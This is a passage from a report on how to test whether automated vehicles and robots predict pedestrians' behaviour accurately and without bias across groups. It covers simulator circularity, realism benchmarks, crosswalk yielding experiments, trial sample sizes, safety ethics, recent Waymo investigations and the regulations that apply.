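In a simulator, this check compares the model with simulated pedestrians. Whether the result applies to real people depends on where the simulated pedestrians' behaviour came from.

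### When simulated people share the model's mistakes

Let $m$ be the tested model's probability that a pedestrian will cross, $s$ the share of simulated pedestrians who cross, and $r$ the share of real ones. Then

$$\text{error in the test} = |m - s|, \qquad \text{error on the street} = |m - r|$$

In the earlier example of overestimated rationality, the model predicted that 5% of pedestrians would cross when 27% would. If a similar language model drives the simulated pedestrians, about 50 in 1,000 will cross and the tested model will look well calibrated, even though 270 would cross on a real street. More simulated runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong crossing rate.

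Choosing a language model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which covers 15 open models, warns that two models may agree because they share an error, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct. More accurate models may therefore make the problem worse, though neither study involved pedestrians.

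Robotics researchers already use such simulators. *SocRATES* (2024) has a language model write the situations in which a robot meets people. In *GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026), a user types a request, such as seven people queuing at a hospital reception, and a version of Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen writes a program for each person's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated screenshots of the results for plausibility and gave GROVE's scenes 6.7 to 7.7 out of 10, higher than either rival system. The evaluation did not have people rate the scenes or compare them with recordings of a real hospital.

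GROVE is only partly circular. The language model decides where people go and whether they queue or talk, while conventional software finds their routes and keeps them from bumping into each other. Such a simulator could still reveal a robot's errors about distance, but it might not reveal errors about what people want.

The clearest evidence of what goes wrong when language models simulate people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 language models playing the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and they seldom pushed back when the agent made an error, so the agent looked more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human customers,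 the best model scored 76, compared with 93 for people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers were also worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If the same holds for pedestrians, a circular test would be least reliable for some of the groups that most need protection. A simulated pedestrian who is too cooperative would wait whenever a car failed to slow, which could hide the car's failure.

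Test designers can reduce the risk by basing the simulated people on a source that the tested model did not learn from. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the rules for a public benchmark of simulated road users, requires separate models for the car and the other road users, so that the same simulated traffic can test new versions of the car. Waymo's own driver and simulator, by contrast, derive from one foundation model. Separate models can still share errors if they learned from the same text or recordings.

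Two checks can reveal circularity. The first is to repeat the test with different simulated people and see whether the result holds. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does this for driving in general, with five planners and four kinds of simulated traffic. The second is to plant a known error, for example by making simulated pedestrians cross five times as often as the tested model predicts. If the scores barely change, the test can't detect a wrong prior.

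### How realistic are the simulated people?

Most models of realistic traffic learn from recorded trajectories. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents benchmark, a model is given one second of real traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian. The benchmark compares these versions with the recording on features such as speed, distance to others and collisions, and gives a higher score if they make what really happened look likely.

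The table shows some published scores from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) and Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. The versions of the score and the sets of scenes differ, so small differences between scores mean little.

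| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.40 |
| Hand-written traffic rules (SUMO) | 0.65 |
| Learned by practising against copies of themselves | 0.68 |
| The same, with some human data | 0.73 |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 0.76 |
| Exact copy of the recording | 0.82 |
| Exact copy without collisions or leaving the road | 0.72 |

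The last row shows a flaw in the score. Half of the score depends on collisions and leaving the road, and Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of a sample of recorded paths, almost certainly because of labelling errors. A model that drives exactly like people but never crashes loses points for not reproducing these collisions. The model that imitated 52 days of data scored highest of the learned models, even though it collided more often than the others in its study.

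The score has further gaps when used to test a prior about pedestrians. It ignores when events happen within the eight seconds, so it may not penalize a simulated pedestrian who hesitates at the wrong moment. Its time-to-collision measure covers only vehicles. Recordings also contain few dangerous encounters, so a model trained on them has few examples of the cases that matter most.

**Behavioural experiments.** In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) built a simulated pedestrian from findings about human perception and movement. It judges distances imprecisely, reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds and takes about 0.35 seconds to act. It can stop, walk, run or step back. It learned to cross the road by trial and error in the CARLA driving simulator. It earned 40 points for reaching the other side and lost 120 for being hit,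 with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and running.

Without being told to, the simulated pedestrian reproduced ten patterns known from studies of real people. For example, it hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted a gap it had earlier refused after a long enough wait, and set off sooner when a car stopped further away. The effects mostly matched those in real people in direction, not size. Cars hit it in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Both rates are far above those on real streets, though the researchers had set the simulated drivers not to yield.

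This simulated pedestrian uses none of a language model's priors about people, and an engineer can inspect every assumption behind it. But it only uses marked crossings, ignores traffic lights and doesn't vary by age or mobility. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment in which 32 children responded to hazards more slowly than 44 adults, so a test that compares groups needs more than one type of pedestrian.

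Gui, Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a language model and real pedestrians in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026). In a closed area, 20 people each crossed six times in front of a real automated vehicle driving at up to 20 km/h. The researchers then gave a vision-language model a description of each person, based on a questionnaire, and showed it video of the same vehicle one second at a time. After each second, the model chose whether to move or stop.

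People and simulated pedestrians set off at almost the same time on average, 5.07 and 5.25 seconds respectively, but the standard deviation was 1.67 seconds for people and only 0.72 for simulated pedestrians. If the times followed a bell curve, which the real ones did not, about 11% of people would set off within three seconds, compared with 0.1% of simulated pedestrians. A car tested on the simulated group would almost never meet the early starters, who leave it the least time to react.

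The simulated pedestrians also missed interpretations that only a few people held. The vehicle displayed eyes that looked towards a pedestrian when it was safe to cross. Two of the 20 people thought the eyes showed where the vehicle would drive next, but none of the simulated pedestrians did. The simulated pedestrians' behaviour varied partly because the researchers had rewritten the descriptions after early versions behaved rigidly, for example by always stopping.

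*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) deliberately adds variety through styles such as aggressive, drunk and distracted. This can produce difficult encounters, but a language model's portrayal of a drunk road user is itself a prior about people.

Simulators for robots that move through crowds differ in whether pedestrians react to the robot. According to GROVE's review of earlier simulators, SocNavBench replays real pedestrians, who can't react, while HuNavSim 2.0 gives each person their own reactions. In *SocialNav* (2025), simulated pedestrians walk to random destinations at about 1 metre per second without adjusting for the robot. This makes them hard to avoid, but it can't test whether the robot correctly predicts that someone will step aside. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) lists different clothing and body types as future work, so counterfactual pairs that vary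 these traits would require additions to that simulator.

### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Simulation predicts some physical results well. *Sim2Val* (2025) rebuilt events from road tests by replaying two seconds of the recording and simulating the next eight. Measures such as the car's position in its lane and its distance from the nearest road user correlated highly with those from the real drive. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that combining simulated and real robot trials can cut the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%.

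A 20% to 25% reduction in the number of real trials is modest. If simulated runs are unlimited and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ with real outcomes, the number of real trials needed falls to 1 − ρ² of the original, so a reduction of this size corresponds to a correlation of only 0.45 to 0.5.

Other comparisons found large errors. A simulator in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) overstated a vehicle's peak sideways acceleration by a factor of 3.5 to 11, which the researchers discovered only by driving the real vehicle. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system that could complete a real route failed it every time in an ordinary simulator but completed it every time when the simulator used photorealistic images, though there were only three runs of each. Artificial-looking images could therefore make a model confabulate in simulation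 when it would not on a real street, which may be why Alpamayo 1.5 invented animals and speed bumps in CARLA.

Two models can also rank differently in simulation and on a track. The closed-loop version of ReCogDrive did best in closed-loop simulation but worse than the open-loop version on Luo and colleagues' track. The open-loop version also did better in the simpler open-loop simulation test, with collision-free plans in 77% of cases compared with 53% for the closed-loop version. Five track trials each are too few to tell which kind of simulation better predicts track results.

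Almost all of this evidence concerns vehicles, cameras and robot arms. Gui and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones in the same encounter, but no published study appears to have found that a car treats two groups differently in simulation and then checked whether it does so on a road. *Physical AI* warns that any agreement between simulated and real results has to be measured again when the system or the conditions change. For a car that predicts pedestrians' movements, a software update or a new city would be such a change.

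## What can field trials show, and how large must they be?

To find out whether a car treats groups of pedestrians differently on a real road, researchers have to send people to a crossing and record what happens. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with automated vehicles, but experiments with human drivers show how to set one up and how easily it can be too small.

### The Portland crosswalk experiment

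Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014; journal version 2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, yielded less readily to Black pedestrians than to white ones. They recruited three Black and three white men in their twenties, of similar height and build, and dressed them in identical grey shirts and khaki trousers. The men took turns at a marked crossing in the middle of a block. Each man stepped up to the kerb when the first cars from a traffic light were about 90 metres away, turned slightly towards them, tried to make eye contact, and stayed on the kerb until a driver yielded. Two observers counted the passing cars and timed the wait.

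Each man made 15 crossings, and 88 of the 90 trials were usable. Black men waited 32% longer than white men on average (9.79 seconds compared with 7.40). About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one yielded (2.02 compared with 0.98). Both differences were statistically significant. The first car stopped in 49% of trials with Black men and 56% with white men, a gap that chance could easily produce.

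The weak point is the small number of pedestrians. Each group had only three men, so one who looked hesitant could shift his group's average, even if their clothes were closely matched.

Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, ran a larger experiment at another Portland crossing and included women as well as men. Before the city marked the crossing, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, too few to compare groups. After the city added stripes and signs, a driver eventually yielded in 97% of 409 trials. The first car stopped for white pedestrians in 59% of trials and for Black pedestrians in 49%, a gap on a measure that had been inconclusive in the earlier study. Waiting times did not differ, so the experiment did not reproduce the longer wait found earlier. When drivers yielded, they stopped past the stop line in 71% of trials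 with Black men, compared with 48% with white men.

Results from Las Vegas are mixed too. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) compared how drivers treated one Black woman and one white woman, and found that, in a high-income neighbourhood, more cars drove through the crossing while the Black woman was in the road. In *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians* (Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues, 2020), 31% of cars yielded to white pedestrians and 25% to non-white pedestrians. With only 461 cars, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. Together, the four studies suggest that some human drivers are biased, but no measure shows this bias consistently.

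### What changes when the car drives itself

The Portland experiment sampled about 170 drivers, each making a separate decision. Automated cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so a thousand encounters with them would test the same decision-making system a thousand times. A single software update could correct a bias in every car, but any update could also make the trial's result obsolete.

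Goddard and colleagues could not tell why a driver failed to stop. An automated car's logs can show whether it detected the pedestrian, what probability it assigned to their crossing, and when it began to slow. Engineers could then distinguish a failure to detect someone from a decision not to yield. They could also rerun the recorded encounters with and without the language model's contribution, where the design allows it. Without this comparison, a trial measures the combined effect of the detector, the driving data and any prior from text.

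Traffic conditions can easily hide a difference between groups. In *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), human drivers yielded 75% of the time when an oncoming vehicle had yielded and 3% when it had not. They yielded in 64% of encounters at crossings with pedestrian signs and 30% at crossings without them. A trial should therefore alternate pedestrians from each group at the same crossing and count only encounters in which no other driver has already yielded or failed to yield.

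Matching participants is also harder when the trait affects movement. Goddard and colleagues could dress six men alike, but a wheelchair user and a person on foot differ in height, speed and outline. A trial could show that wheelchair users wait longer without showing whether the car responded to the wheelchair or to how it moved.

### How many encounters?

The *power* of a trial is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the true yield rates for two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

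$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

encounters. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For yield rates of 95% and 90%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 430. The last column of the table assumes 18 crossings a day, the pace of the first Portland study.

| Yield rates to tell apart | Encounters per group | Time for both groups |
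|---|---|---|
| 92% and 61% | 25 | 3 days |
| 69% and 50% | 100 | 11 days |
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 48 days |
| 99.5% and 99% | 4,700 | 520 days |
| 99.95% and 99.9% | 47,000 | 14 years |

The top row matches the drop in Qwen-3's yield rate when the text described the pedestrian as female, and the second row matches the illustrative gap that missed detections create between adults and children. A car with either problem would fail a short trial. GPT-4o's differences of about half a percentage point would take well over a year to confirm.

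A trial needs fewer encounters to detect a difference in timing than a difference in a yes-or-no outcome. With the averages and spread that Goddard and colleagues measured, about 65 crossings per group would give 80% power to detect the difference in waiting time. Detecting the difference in how often the first car stopped would take about 850 per group. Their study had about 44 crossings per group. A trial with automated cars should therefore record when each car starts to slow and how far from the pedestrian it stops, as well as whether it stops.

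The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but crossings by the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person crosses *m* times and the correlation between their crossings is ρ, researchers must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 15 crossings each and an illustrative ρ of 0.05, the 430 encounters become about 730, or 49 people per group. At that correlation, three people provide the equivalent of at most 3/0.05 = 60 independent encounters, however often they cross.

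A trial may record no rare failures, such as collisions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible after the trial, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 encounters without a failure, the car could still fail 1% of the time. Showing that it hits fewer than one pedestrian in a million encounters would take 3 million encounters without a collision. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the same assurance for wheelchair users would take 300 million encounters overall.

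### Which biases need another method?

A street trial with several hundred encounters per group can detect a gap of five percentage points or more in yielding rates, or a difference of a second or two in waiting time. It cannot compare collision rates, and it cannot isolate the effect of a label such as a person's religion, because no two people move identically. Simulation with counterfactual pairs is better for isolating that effect.

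Fleet logs can reveal much smaller gaps. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said in October 2025 that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. If a car met a pedestrian waiting at a crossing without lights once every ten miles, and 1% of those pedestrians used wheelchairs (both figures are invented), the fleet would record 2,000 encounters with wheelchair users a week and reach 4,700 in less than three weeks.

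But nobody has matched the people in those logs. Suppose one group makes 80% of its crossings at sites with pedestrian signs and another makes 40%. If human drivers yield 64% of the time at sites with signs and 30% at sites without them, they would yield to the first group 57% of the time and the second 44%, even if they treated both groups the same at each site. An analyst would have to compare people at the same site under similar traffic, and would need a lawful way to identify each person's group. Outsiders also depend on the company to release the data.

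Logs are also better than field trials for finding confabulated pedestrians. Engineers can search them for hard stops where no sensor recorded a person, whereas researchers can't schedule a confabulation during a trial.

### From the test track to open service

A cautious programme starts on a closed track with dummies. A dummy can be the size of a child or sit in a wheelchair, and a collision hurts no one. But a dummy doesn't look at the car or change its mind, so these trials test detection and braking better than they test predictions about intentions. Small samples are a problem here too. With five runs per model, as on Luo and colleagues' track, a model that never failed could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 45%.

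Next, engineers can run the predictor without giving it control, often called *shadow mode*. A person or an older system drives while the new model logs its predictions, and engineers compare them with what people went on to do. This tests a prior about people against real pedestrians, including those whom simulated crowds represent badly, without adding risk from the new model. If the model gave a 5% chance of crossing to a group of whom 27% crossed, engineers could see the error in the logs. As with replay, they could not see how those people would have reacted to the new model's driving, and the human driver's slowing can leak into the model's input.

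In supervised operation, the model drives and a person can take over. Each takeover may hide a failure, so engineers need to work out what the car would have done and count that outcome. A supervisor who reacts sooner for children than for adults could hide a real gap in how safely the model drives around the two groups. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for driving without a human in the car, because supervision and simulation can "unconsciously smooth over" new situations. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its point about supervisors is sound.

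Open service should begin on few streets and at low speeds, with a rule set in advance for when to withdraw the cars. Testing must continue after launch, because pedestrians who learn that a car always stops may start walking in front of it, and predictions that were accurate at launch can become wrong.

### Limits on staging danger

Ethical limits make field trials less like real street crossings. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle that sometimes did not slow down. The volunteers gave written consent. The vehicle's speed was capped at 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps that slowed them by a similar proportion. A passenger could cut the motors by releasing a handle.

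The vehicle hit nobody, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without someone ready to stop the vehicle. When Soni and Fox fitted a model to everyone's choices, they found that people acted as if a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions in real traffic. The experiment needed these precautions to be acceptable, but they probably changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

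The vehicle's software also had to ignore pedestrians when mapping obstacles, so the handle replaced the automatic protection that would normally stop the vehicle. Testing a prior is generally difficult because a working safety layer may hide a bad prediction, but removing the layer puts people at risk.

Kahn and colleagues kept their pedestrians on the kerb for safety. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once someone has stepped into the road, so the Portland studies measured courtesy more than obedience to the law. Zhang and Soh avoided endangering participants by showing their robot with a knife only on video. Adults who use wheelchairs or canes can volunteer for a trial, but no researcher should ask a child to run out from behind a car. Evidence about that situation must come from dummies, simulation, and incidents that occur outside trials.

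### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

One such incident happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and crossed quickly in front of it. An empty Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

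NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. This concerns what the car should predict before it detects anyone. If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 metres from 10 mph. A higher predicted probability of hidden children could have justified the lower speed, but neither investigator has published a finding on the cause.

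Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August update that changed how the software predicted "the intended behavior of other agents". As a result, the software misclassified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way. No collision resulted.

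Violations continued after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing the recall in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the update. At least one incident had a human cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

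The public record on pavement robots is thinner. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light and a bus hit it. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that nine people were hurt. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, standing passengers fell when the bus driver braked, and the operator, Starship, blamed lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals. That explanation concerns reading a traffic light, not predicting people. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot repeatedly struck the woman bringing the case. No court has yet confirmed her allegation.

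No official investigation appears to have compared how automated vehicles or robots treat older or disabled people with how they treat others. One of the Austin violations involved a bus on a special-needs route, but that doesn't show that the passengers' disabilities affected how the car behaved.

No investigator or company has publicly traced any of these incidents to a language model's expectations about people. Such a cause is possible, because Waymo's vision-language model contributes to predictions about other road users. But the recall report doesn't mention a language model, and its statement that the software "reasoned" that it should proceed isn't evidence that one was involved.

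### What the law requires

US rules mainly produce evidence after something has gone wrong. A standing order from NHTSA requires operators to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo's report prompted the Santa Monica investigation. Federal rules also require manufacturers to formally report any safety defect they find, as in the bus recall. These reports cover failures but not the encounters that went well, so nobody can use them to calculate a yield rate for any group.

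The EU and UK put more weight on approval before use. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document their safety case and pass tests that include pedestrians. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Neither law itself sets a minimum yield rate for children, older people or disabled people, or specifies a street trial that compares them with other pedestrians.
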